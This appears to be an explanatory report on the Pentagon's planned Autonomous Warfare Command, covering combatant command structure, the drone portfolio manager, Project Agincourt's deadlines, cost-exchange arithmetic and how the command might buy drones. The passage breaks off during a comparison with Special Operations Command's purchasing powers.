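# The US Autonomous Warfare Command and the precedent of Space Command

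## What a US combatant command is

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Autowarcom), a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would build up drones, robots and military AI across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). The team preparing it aims to have a minimal version working by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

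A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in operations and answers to the president through the defense secretary. The services are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Since 1986, their legal job has been to recruit, train and equip units until they are ready for use, which is called force generation. The combatant commands then direct those units in wars and other operations.

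### Who prepares forces and who uses them

The split grew out of a dispute that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces to the end of the Second World War. President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, but critics feared that a unified military leadership would grow strong enough to threaten civilian control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a council of the service heads, led by a chairman, that advised the president but had no power to command. Combatant commands also existed, but the service chiefs still administered them and could use that role to influence ongoing operations.

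For decades it was unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders ran military operations. Some observers blamed this confusion for the failure of Operation Eagle Claw, the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and for the disaster in Beirut in 1983, when a truck bomb destroyed the barracks of Marines deployed there. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, which set the arrangement that still holds.

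Under that arrangement, two lines of authority run from the president. Orders for operations go to the defense secretary and then directly to the combatant commander, bypassing the heads of the services. Authority over everything that comes before operations goes to the defense secretary and then to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. (The Navy secretary also oversees the Marine Corps, and the Air Force secretary the Space Force.) Units that do not belong to a combatant command stay with their service under this second line.

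The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, currently General Dan Caine, does not command any forces. By law he is the principal military adviser to the president and the defense secretary. He may pass the secretary's orders to the commanders, and communications between the secretary and the commanders go through him unless the president or secretary directs otherwise, according to the U.S. Army War College. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plan calls for major power shifts within U.S. military* (2025) reports that officials working on a reorganization in late 2025 considered letting the chairman command forces, but some of them found the idea unclear, and it could have conflicted with the 1986 act.

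A component command is the part of a service assigned to a particular combatant command. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, for instance, is the Navy's component at Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Its sailors belong to the Navy, but its admiral takes operational orders from Central Command. Hegseth has promised that each service will set up a component for Autowarcom too (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

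An example makes the division easier to see. Suppose the Army sends a drone company to the Middle East:

- The Army recruited the soldiers, taught them to fly and bought the aircraft, and the Army secretary answers for all of that.
- Transportation Command, another combatant command, arranges the journey.
- On arrival the company joins the Army's component at Central Command. From then on the four-star commander of Central Command decides where the drones fly and what they attack, within the orders that come down from the president and the defense secretary.
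- The Army goes on supplying the company with pay, spare parts, replacement aircraft and, in time, a fresh company to relieve it.

If the enemy learns to jam this model of drone and the crews need a different one, Central Command can press for it. The needs of combatant commands do shape what the Pentagon buys, but the Army writes the budget and manages the purchase. Even the money for the operation typically reaches the component through the Army. The Congressional Research Service has found no public way for Congress to directly track what each combatant command spends.

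Autowarcom would also do some of the services' work. Vincent reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, describe its mission partly as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned systems. Building and sustaining equipment is normally the services' responsibility, so Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over budget, purchasing, training and personnel that normally belong to a service.

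### The eleven existing commands

The military had eleven combatant commands when Hegseth spoke, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Six are plainly geographic, each responsible for an area of the world: Africa Command, Central Command, European Command, Northern Command (North America), Pacific Command and Southern Command (Latin America and the Caribbean).

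A functional command has a task instead of a region. It works worldwide and provides the regional commanders and the services with some special capability, in the description of the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Command Plan and Combatant Commands*, a report from 2013. Four commands fit that description without difficulty:

- Cyber Command defends military networks and carries out operations against those of opponents.
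- Special Operations Command prepares units such as the Navy SEALs and the Army's Special Forces for missions anywhere, and unusually has purchasing powers of its own.
- Strategic Command is responsible for nuclear deterrence and the nuclear forces behind it.
- Transportation Command moves troops and equipment by air, land and sea.

The eleventh, Space Command, conducts military operations in space and supports forces on the ground with services such as satellite communications and missile warning. It is hard to classify as either geographic or functional. The Pentagon has formally treated it as a geographic command, with an area that starts 100 kilometers above sea level, but much of its daily work is supporting other commanders, as functional commands do. One option that Pentagon planners drew up in late 2025 would have put the major regional commands under one new headquarters, and Space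 Command and Transportation Command under another, called Support Command.

Autowarcom would be a functional command, since autonomy is not tied to a region. It would be slightly unusual among functional commands because every service and every other combatant command already uses drones and robots. By contrast, few units outside Transportation Command fly whole brigades across an ocean.

In December 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Joint Staff, the planning staff that serves the chairman, had prepared a plan to cut the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight. The plan would have put Central, European and Africa Commands under a new International Command, and Northern and Southern Commands under an Americas Command. Officials had also discussed cutting the number to six by also putting Special Operations, Space and Cyber Commands under a single Global Command. A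 senior defense official said the aim was faster decisions. Chuck Hagel, a former defense secretary, objected that commands exist to head off problems early and that merging too many of them loses some of that ability.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending, limited funds for the "modification or consolidation of geographic combatant commands" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Before spending money on such a change, the Pentagon had to submit a detailed account of the costs and the effects on alliances, then wait at least 60 days.

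By late 2026 the merger had not happened, and the changes in the Americas were one level below the combatant commands. The Army combined several of its own headquarters into a Western Hemisphere Command, which despite its name and its four-star general is a component command serving both Northern and Southern Commands. Then, on 4 August 2026, Southern Command activated a new joint task force for the hemisphere (U.S. Southern Command, 2026). Southern Command was one of the headquarters that the December plan would have demoted, but it was still operating under its own commander. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was interviewed for *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) and saw both moves as organizational rather than as preparation for urgent military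 action.

In June 2026 the Pentagon changed Indo-Pacific Command's name back to Pacific Command, which it had used until 2018 (Simkins 2026, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*). In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service said that a Senate bill to establish five geographic commands would mirror the current structure, but did not explain why the bill had five and not six. Reuters still counted eleven commands in all at the end of that month, so the discrepancy probably comes from the bill or the summary of it, rather than from a command having closed.

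### The Unified Command Plan

The Unified Command Plan, a classified document, assigns each combatant command its missions, responsibilities and forces, and sets the boundaries of the geographic commands. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviews it at least every two years, and the president approves changes. The Pentagon notifies Congress of significant revisions, but lawmakers take no part in the review and must influence the plan by other means, such as legislation.

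Many revisions to the Unified Command Plan only change the boundaries between commands' areas. The Pentagon moved Israel into Central Command's area in 2021 and Greenland into Northern Command's in June 2025, the month the government published notice that President Trump had approved a new version of the plan, according to PRIA's *New Unified Command Plan Reshuffles U.S. Military Leadership Globally* (2025). When a large operation crosses a boundary, the plan provides for the defense secretary to form a task force and assign it to one of the commanders concerned.

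Adding a command is a much bigger step, but the process favors it. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* argues that the two-year cycle invites infighting over budgets and authority, and that officials find it easier to add structure than to realign or remove what they have. Consistent with this, the number of combatant commands rose from nine in 2013 to eleven in 2019, with the addition of Cyber Command in 2018 and Space Command in 2019. The one serious recent attempt to reduce the number has so far removed none.

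### Rank, and the rung below

Every combatant commander is a four-star general or admiral, the highest rank that American officers now hold. The president nominates the commander and the Senate confirms the nominee. The rank matters a good deal inside the Pentagon because the service chiefs also have four stars. A combatant commander who wants something from the Army or the Navy deals with its chief as an equal, and can take a disagreement directly to the defense secretary.

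Hegseth had promised to reduce the number of four-star officers. The December 2025 plan would have cut the number who report directly to him, but Autowarcom would add one.

A lesser alternative to a combatant command is a sub-unified command, a joint headquarters inside an existing combatant command that is responsible for one mission, area or function. A combatant commander can create one with the defense secretary's approval, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Its head reports to that commander rather than directly to the secretary. Cyber Command spent its first eight years as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command before it became a combatant command. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Hegseth told lawmakers at a House hearing on 29 April 2026 that they would soon see a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, but five months later he announced a full combatant command.

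On 21 April 2026, U.S. Southern Command announced its own "Autonomous Warfare Command" in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This body exists to support Southern Command's work in its region. It is separate from Autowarcom, which would serve the whole military.

### When a command counts as working

A new military organization reaches initial operational capability (IOC) when it is declared able to do a minimum version of its job. It reaches full operational capability later, when it can do the whole job. The minimum varies from case to case and can be modest.

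The Army's Western Hemisphere Command shows how modest initial operational capability (IOC) can be. The Army activated the command in December 2025 and planned for it to reach IOC by February 2026 and full capability by that summer, if it met all the conditions, according to an account from Joint Base San Antonio in Texas. At IOC, the headquarters was to come under Northern and Southern Commands and "prepare to accept" the authorities of an Army headquarters for the region, but it would not necessarily hold them yet. The goal was this limited even though the Army was merging three headquarters that already had staffs, buildings and routines.

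Autowarcom's target date for initial operational capability is 1 October 2027. The Pentagon could meet it with a confirmed commander, a staff and a short list of tasks, even if the services still held most of the forces and purchasing programs that the command is supposed to run.

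## How the plan took shape, 2023 to December 2026

Before Autowarcom, the Pentagon had already missed one deadline of its own for fielding drones in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to give troops several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were to be cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks presented them as a way to counter China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

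For Replicator, Hicks's office worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in technology from commercial companies. They mostly picked drones that the services were already developing or buying, then used money and senior leaders' attention to speed them up. Replicator bought little itself, and the services still had to train the crews and maintain the equipment. In September 2024 Hicks's follow-on effort, Replicator 2, turned to protecting bases against small drones.

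By August 2025 Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands. Press reports that fall gave several reasons: some of the drones were unreliable, others were too expensive or took too long to build in quantity, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control many drones from different makers at once. The Pentagon ended Replicator and moved its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. That command has its own purchasing powers, so DAWG had less need to wait for the services than Replicator did, which was probably one reason for the move.

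Hegseth had meanwhile begun a drone program of his own. On 10 July 2025 he sent senior officials a memo on what he called drone dominance, promising to build up American drone manufacturers, arm combat units with cheap drones and train troops to fight with them. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*, saw this as the low end of a strategy to buy vast numbers of disposable drones alongside a smaller number of expensive, highly capable ones. Nearly a year later Hegseth still thought the country had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". By then he had started to change organization as well as procurement.

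### From a sub-unified command to a full one

Hegseth first publicly mentioned the command on 29 April 2026, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare". At the time, the Pentagon was presenting a budget request that would raise DAWG's funding from roughly $226 million to about $54 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*.

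A sub-unified command needs a parent command, and Hegseth did not name one. Special Operations Command was an obvious candidate because DAWG was already there. He was almost certainly not referring to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Southern Command had announced eight days earlier, because it already had a parent and a regional job. MeriTalk describes that job as working with allies against cartel networks and responding to major disasters. The regional command was also meant to coordinate with DAWG. By the end of April, the Pentagon had an autonomous warfare group and a regional autonomous warfare command, and had promised a third organization.

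The Senate Armed Services Committee then went further than Hegseth had, proposing a full combatant command for autonomous warfare on 11 June. Hegseth publicly adopted the idea of a four-star command more than three months later. The timing bears on how much of Autowarcom is his own invention, and suggests he had some reason to expect support in the Senate.

### One manager for drones

Hegseth next put most of the military's drone programs under one official, rather than creating either kind of command. He did this in a memo signed on 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The official's title is abbreviated DRPM-UxS, but this report uses "drone manager". (President Trump gave the Defense Department its second name, the Department of War, by executive order in 2025. Changing the legal name would take an act of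 Congress.)

The drone manager's portfolio covers:

- small and medium-sized drones, in the Pentagon's weight groups 1 to 3, which stop at 1,320 pounds
- unmanned boats, except the Navy's current program for a medium-sized one
- unmanned submarines, in coordination with a separate manager for submarines
- ground robots
- software for autonomy, AI and swarming
- defenses against other people's drones
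- the supply and repair of all these systems, and the online marketplaces where units can order them.

Hegseth excluded the Pentagon's largest programs, which the law classes as major acquisitions. The drone manager is therefore responsible for a quadcopter that an infantry squad carries in a backpack, but the Reaper, a drone with the wingspan of a small airliner, is too heavy to qualify.

Hegseth kept DAWG but made its director a subordinate of the drone manager, who would now direct its missions and money. Its staff and their positions stayed where they were. He did much the same with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's team for defending against small drones. This put the two halves of Replicator's work, attacking with drones and defending against them, under one official again. It also gave DAWG a new superior within about a year of its creation.

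The drone manager has considerable power over the services. If the Army and the Marine Corps each plan to buy a small scouting drone, for example, and the two models cannot share a controller, the manager can set a common technical standard and direct changes to both budgets. If a service objects to the budget change, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg settles the dispute. Hicks's office had used its influence to speed up the services' own programs. Hegseth instead told the service secretaries to carry out the manager's instructions on drone purchases, as far as the law and the rules for moving money allow.

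However, he did not let the manager direct operations. The manager may borrow people and organizations from across the Pentagon, but this authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". In the terms of the 1986 arrangement, the drone manager's role was only to help prepare forces, which meant influencing which drones a unit flew but not where it flew them.

Hegseth also gave the manager 90 days from appointment to identify every existing program in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule, staff and performance. He probably would not have asked for this if anyone in the Pentagon already had a complete list.

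The job was empty at first. When the Pentagon released the memo on 1 July, a spokesperson would not tell reporters whether even an interim director had been chosen, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD's scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. On 5 August, the Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, who would work with the Pentagon's. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, presented the office as a way to fix years of fragmented buying. It may well help, since the drone manager needs someone in each service to carry out instructions. But the Navy's move also shows that the services were building their own drone organizations while Hegseth was consolidating the programs.

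### The Quantico speech

On 30 September, Hegseth announced the full combatant command, to be in place by 1 October 2027, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. His audience included captains, staff sergeants and their naval equivalents. He also announced cuts to 20 percent of generals, according to the Associated Press's *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026).

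The bigger change was to the organization's role. In June Hegseth had kept the drone manager away from operations, but at Quantico he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He told the audience that the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone would win wars. Soldiers find out at the front what has stopped working, engineers and companies change it, and the new version goes back to the front. On this view, an office that only buys drones hears about their failures late and at second hand.

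This is a reasonable argument for bringing buyers and users closer together, but a weaker one for a combatant command, because Hegseth could have linked the drone manager's office to units in the field without one. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's announcement, credits the Drone Dominance buying program with delivering thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. If that figure is right, it complicates Hegseth's case, because an ordinary purchasing program with no special command delivered systems in the thousands after Replicator had failed to do so by its deadline. But the figure does not show how many of those systems worked in combat or how quickly anyone improved them, which is what Hegseth says the command is for.

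Hegseth also announced that each military department would begin phasing in new job categories for troops who specialize in autonomous systems. He reasoned that the military needs career paths to keep what these troops learn. Without such paths, a soldier who becomes good with drones may have to move to other work to earn a promotion.

### Project Agincourt

Hegseth set up Project Agincourt as an interim step between the speech and a working command. He named it after the 1415 battle in which an English army used the longbow to beat a larger French one, and compared the longbow to cheap drones and the French armor to expensive older weapons. Vincent notes that Hegseth left out France's eventual victory in the Hundred Years' War.

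Project Agincourt and the drone manager's work are two jobs for largely the same team. The drone manager's office runs drone programs for the military as it exists today, and Hegseth directed it to lead Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the future command. He also wants the team to spend the coming year trying out the buying method that the command would later use. In a 30 September memo, he wrote that the effort should produce a repeatable way of buying that gives troops "the ability to adapt in combat", and should not aim at any one drone. Vincent quotes the memo in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (2026).

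Evangelista, an experienced federal contracting official who once helped set up a Pentagon marketplace for commercial AI products, now leads purchasing in the drone manager's office. On LinkedIn, she describes the role as both changing how that office buys and laying the foundation for Autowarcom. This overlap helps the planners by giving them real programs and money to practice on. It also means that by October 2027 the same people will have spent a year running much of what the command would take over, which would make the change harder to refuse or undo.

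Hegseth appointed Owen West as chief executive officer and Max Strasiser as chief operating officer to run the team like a company. West is a Marine Corps veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs. Before his appointment he directed DIU, where he cut seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", the networks that connect sensors to weapons. Hegseth made him responsible for strategic risk, resources and scale.

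Strasiser is a Navy SEAL and a senior chief petty officer, an enlisted rank. He led the development of unmanned boats, aircraft and containerized systems at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, an elite SEAL unit, and was the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school. His job is to solve operational problems and keep the work connected to combat. Enlisted sailors rarely help direct the creation of a four-star headquarters, and Hegseth presumably intended the appointment to show that people who use the equipment would have a say in it.

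West took a leave of absence from DIU rather than formally giving it up. His deputy Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor who had led the Drone Dominance Program, became acting director, as Vincent reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (2026). Under the June memo, DIU is the main point of contact between the drone manager and commercial companies, so West's new office now depends on his former deputy's office for its dealings with industry. The two men had also worked together in the Pentagon on the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

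The reporting line moved up at the same time. In June Hegseth had placed the drone manager under Feinberg. By 2 October West was to report directly to Hegseth, according to an official who spoke to Vincent, and Strasiser also reports to Hegseth. This gives them the same access to the secretary as a combatant commander. It probably also helps them deal with the services, because a general who dislikes an instruction from West can appeal only to Hegseth. But the project now depends heavily on Hegseth's interest and time in office.

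Over the next three weeks the team explained itself in public. Hegseth and West appeared with the service secretaries at an Army convention on 14 October, where Hegseth made his promise about service components. A week later West and Strasiser published an open letter to the military and to industry. They wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and proposed to judge themselves by how fast they get troops a scalable solution to a problem in the field, and to give little weight to paperwork milestones. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a plan to give frontline troops direct control of purchasing decisions and money.

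The standard in the letter is a good one, because Replicator's main measure was the number of systems delivered, and a thousand drones that the enemy can jam are of little use. But outsiders can't tell whether the time from problem to solution has improved unless the Pentagon publishes how long it takes now. The letter was thin as a roadmap, at least in that account of it. It explained how the team wanted to work but gave little idea of what would happen when. At about the same time, Cancian, the retired Marine colonel at CSIS, reviewed Hegseth's announcements in *Reshaping Defense* (2026). He judged that some had support from both parties and some faced opposition, but that all faced a long process.

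### The November memo

On 30 November, two months after the speech, West and Strasiser set out the dates in a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies. They announced that the command's mission had official approval and listed what Project Agincourt would deliver. Vincent obtained the memo and published its contents on 2 December.

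| Deadline | What is due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the joint force on carrying out the plan; directions to the services on career fields for robotics | Deadline has passed; completion unconfirmed |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress on purchasing and service-like authorities | Still ahead |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon's choice of first permanent commander | Still ahead |
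| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability (IOC) | Still ahead |

The first deadline was four days after the date of the memo, so West and Strasiser had presumably finished most of the drafting by then. It is not yet clear whether the team met it, because both items are internal military instructions that the Pentagon could have sent without telling anyone else. Hegseth had said in his Quantico speech that the new job categories were being phased in that day, but two months later the services were still waiting for the instructions on career fields.

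The item on Congress commits West and Strasiser only to conferring with lawmakers by the end of the year, which they can do whether or not lawmakers agree to anything. If legislation does not come, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". How much they could do with delegated authorities is a legal question, but the fallback shows that the team does not intend to wait for a vote.

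The talks with Congress may also begin before the inventory of drone programs is finished. Hegseth allowed 90 days for the inventory. If that period began with West's appointment on 30 September, the inventory is due on 29 December, two days before the deadline for conferring with Congress. Lawmakers who ask early on which programs the new authorities would cover may not get a full answer.

The Pentagon has a January deadline to send President Trump its choice of commander. Nomination and Senate confirmation would still have to follow, so the command could be without a confirmed commander for some months afterward. For now, a civilian on leave from another job and an enlisted sailor are asking four-star officers for cooperation. A general or admiral expected to take over the command would be in a stronger position to ask, even before confirmation.

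In September the Pentagon gave 1 October 2027 as the target for establishing the command. The last date in the memo is the same, but in November West and Strasiser wrote of reaching initial operational capability (IOC) by then. A command can exist well before it reaches IOC, and Space Command reached it about two years after being established.

Read literally, the November target is the more demanding one. Autowarcom would have to open some time before October 2027 to give its staff a few months to start work. But West and Strasiser may be treating the two events as one, with the Pentagon opening the command and declaring IOC on the same day. The Pentagon could do so because it decides what the minimum for IOC is. The milestones Vincent lists include no separate date for establishing the command, which makes this reading somewhat more likely.

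## The command's mission and its power to buy weapons

West and Strasiser's November memo contained an approved mission for Autowarcom, a single sentence that Vincent printed in full. The command is to lead the department "in autonomous warfare by integrating the Joint Force and industry" so that together they "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The purpose is to "operationalize adaptation and deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange".

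This mission is unusual for a combatant command because nearly all of it concerns equipment. Autowarcom would "lead", which could mean anything from giving advice to giving orders. The phrase about delivering combat power is the closest the mission statement comes to saying the command would fight, but it could mean either sending the command's own drone units into battle or supplying drones for Central Command's units to fight with. The first role would require an operations center and forces. The rest of the mission statement suggests the second, which would require engineers, contracting officers and repair depots.

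### The mission, phrase by phrase

The Joint Force consists of the services and combatant commands. "Integrating" it with industry means bringing companies' engineers together with the crews who fly their drones, as Hegseth proposed at Quantico. This should speed up repairs and redesigns, but it also puts vendors in close contact with the people who decide what to buy.

A "scalable" drone can be built in very large numbers without being redesigned. To "sustain" a drone means to keep it flying with batteries, spare parts, repairs and new software. Replicator left that work to the military services.

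"Unmanned" is a broader word than "autonomous". It covers a quadcopter that a soldier steers through video goggles, even though the quadcopter makes no decisions of its own. But it doesn't cover all military AI. The Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that the military used to help choose targets in Iran, isn't a vehicle, so the mission doesn't obviously cover it. Autowarcom could therefore end up responsible for many remote-controlled machines and little of the AI that human planners use.

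To "operationalize adaptation" is to make changing the equipment a routine part of operations, like refueling. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth explained "persistent combat power" at Quantico by comparing expensive weapons, such as Tomahawk missiles, to the lightning in a storm, and cheap drones to the "steady wind and rain" that wears an enemy down. The drones can only have this effect if the supply keeps coming.

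### Winning the cost exchange

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. Axios' *Future of Defense* reports that defenders have been using missiles that cost millions of dollars to shoot down drones that can cost thousands.

The Pentagon did not give unit prices when it announced its 2026 drone deliveries, so this example uses round numbers. Suppose an attack drone costs $20,000 and a defensive missile costs $2 million. An attacker who launches 100 drones spends $2 million. If every missile hits, the defender spends $200 million, a ratio of 100 to 1 in the attacker's favor. If each missile has only an 80 percent chance of hitting and the defender keeps firing until every drone is down, the defender needs about 125 missiles and the ratio rises to 125 to 1.

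In general, if *D* is the price of the drone, *I* the price of the interceptor and *p* its chance of hitting, the ratio is

*R* = *I* / (*p* × *D*)

The defender breaks even when *R* is 1. Against a $20,000 drone, an interceptor that hits half the time has to cost $10,000 or less. This is why the Pentagon wants cheap interceptors even if they miss fairly often. It is also buying cheaper missiles, and under a program called CAMP it could seek as many as 3,500 a year, according to Axios. When American forces attack, the roles reverse, and a cheap American drone that draws an expensive enemy missile is useful even if it never reaches its target.

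The cost ratio leaves out the value of the drone's target. A $2 million missile that saves a barracks full of soldiers is worth its price despite the poor ratio, while a $20,000 drone achieves nothing if the enemy can ignore it. The ratio matters most in a long campaign, when a defender who pays 100 times as much per shot may run out of missiles well before running out of money.

The Pentagon already says it is winning. Its announcement of 6 November, reprinted in Soldier Systems' *DRPM-UxS Deliver Over 25,000 Autonomous and Counter-Unmanned Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), credits the drone manager's office with sending Central Command over 1,300 attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 systems for stopping drones. The total cost was about $782 million. (The office has existed only since 29 June, so some of the year's work presumably belongs to the organizations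 it absorbed.)

These systems are much cheaper than traditional munitions, as the Pentagon claimed. Even if the whole $782 million had gone on the attack drones, each would have cost about $600,000, still well below the multimillion-dollar weapons in the Pentagon's comparison. The average across everything is around $31,000. But the Pentagon also claimed that the deliveries had tipped the cost-exchange ratio "firmly in favor of the United States". That can't be established from prices alone, and the announcement didn't include what the enemy spent, how many interceptors it took to bring down each drone, or how many American drones got through.

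About 94 percent of the items were defensive. A counter-drone system might be a jammer that works for years or an interceptor that works once, so the count is a poor measure of how many attacks Central Command could now stop.

### What Hegseth means by warfighting acquisition

Acquisition is the Pentagon's word for developing, testing and buying equipment. On 7 November 2025 Hegseth issued memos to turn the "Defense Acquisition System" into the "Warfighting Acquisition System", according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. Speed was to be the new system's "organizing principle", according to a line quoted in *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026). A draft obtained by Breaking Defense (2025) called for removing layers of review, putting decision-makers close to the programs they run and penalizing contractors for delays. The services began to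 reorganize accordingly, and the Army named six portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related programs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025).

At Quantico, Hegseth used "warfighting acquisition" to mean a more radical change than the 2025 reform, which moved decisions from review boards to program managers. Project Agincourt is supposed to test a system that gives some of the decisions and some of the money to frontline units and the combatant commands.

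Ukraine already has a system like this. Since August 2025, Ukrainian units have earned points for verified missions, including killing enemy troops, reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. They spend the points in Brave1 Market, a state-run online store with more than 1,100 items. According to a Ukrainian defense ministry statement, more than 400 units ordered about $1 billion of equipment in the store's first year and received around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems. Items in stock arrive in seven days on average.

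Those figures show that a government can let field commanders choose their own drones on a large scale. But a store works best for things that somebody has already designed. A unit facing a new kind of jamming may find nothing on the list that helps, and someone then has to pay to develop a new product before the unit can order it. Awarding units points for results also favors those that are already doing well. A unit that has lost most of its drones to jamming will complete fewer missions and earn fewer points just when it needs new equipment.

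### A request for a drone that resists jamming

Suppose an Army drone company in the Middle East finds in March that the enemy has a new jammer. The jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, and most of the company's drones crash before they reach the front. The crews want drones with radios that can switch to frequencies the jammer doesn't cover.

Ordinarily, the company reports the problem to the Army's component at Central Command, and Central Command supports the request. Army staff then write a requirement, a document setting out what the new drone must do. Because Congress approved the Army's budget before anyone knew about the jammer, the Army has to take the money from another program. For larger sums, it also needs the consent of congressional committees.

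A brigadier general heads the Army's office for unmanned systems, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026). That office arranges a contract, and a contractor builds the new version of the drone. Army testers fly it against a jammer on a range, and a senior acquisition official decides whether to buy it in quantity. The Pentagon has quicker procedures for urgent wartime requests, but largely the same people still have to do largely the same jobs. By the time the new drones arrive, the Army company that asked for them may have gone home. Marines nearby with the same problem may be running a separate process for a different drone.

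Hegseth's June memo for the Department of War has already moved much of this work to the drone manager, at least for systems in the manager's portfolio. The table shows who does each job now and which questions about the planned route neither the memo nor the approved mission settles.

| Step | Who does it since June 2026 | Still open in the June memo and the mission |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | The drone manager writes and refines the requirement | How a unit files a request, and who ranks it against other units' requests |
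| Find the money | The drone manager directs changes to service budgets and requests transfers between programs | How much money, if any, a frontline unit could spend on its own |
| Build | Companies build; the drone manager chooses the contracting office | Whether Autowarcom would have contracting officers of its own |
| Test | The drone manager oversees operational tests and sets safety standards, with help from the services | How much testing could take place in combat, and who outside the manager's office would check the results |
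| Decide to scale | The drone manager decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its delivery to troops | Whether a four-star commander would take over these decisions |

Hegseth made the drone manager the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage. For most programs, that official comes from one of the military services, but the law allows exceptions. Hegseth justified this one by saying that drones are technically complex and urgently needed. Hegseth or Feinberg can take the role back for any individual program.

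If the planned route works as Hegseth describes, the company's report goes straight to a team that includes engineers. The company has money to order a trial batch. Another manufacturer supplies the new radio, which fits because the drone manager has required makers to use common connections. The crews fly the trial batch against the real jammer, and if it works, the manager orders thousands. If radio chips run short, the manager can ask Hegseth for a priority rating that moves the order to the front of suppliers' queues.

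The trial batch is the least certain part, because it depends on letting troops at the front spend money themselves. But in June Hegseth centralized control by putting one official in charge of requirements, standards and budgets. No one may open a new online drone marketplace without that official's approval.

The two approaches can be combined, as they are in Ukraine, where the state runs the store and units choose from it. But units that choose freely will buy many different models, each with its own batteries and spare parts, and a manager who insists on common parts will sometimes refuse a unit the drone it wants. West and Strasiser will have to decide whether free choice or common parts matter more when a company in the field asks for something not on the list.

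### Two commands that already buy equipment

Two combatant commands, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, already have purchasing powers of the kind that Hegseth wants for Autowarcom.

Congress created Special Operations Command in a 1986 law, partly in response to the failed hostage rescue in Iran, and the command opened in April 1987. Supporters of the law thought the services neglected their special operations units when money was short. Under 10 U.S.C. 167, the commander can develop and buy "special operations-peculiar" equipment, meaning equipment that other troops don't need. The commander also has a separate budget and an acquisition executive who supervises the purchases. In the mid-2020s that budget was roughly $13 billion a year, most of it for operations and upkeep rather than new equipment.

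The services still buy all ordinary equipment. For example, the Army supplies a standard Chinook transport helicopter, and Special Operations Command pays for the radar and refueling probe that let it fly low at night deep into hostile territory. The division isn't always clear, but it gives the services and the command a reason not to interfere with each other.

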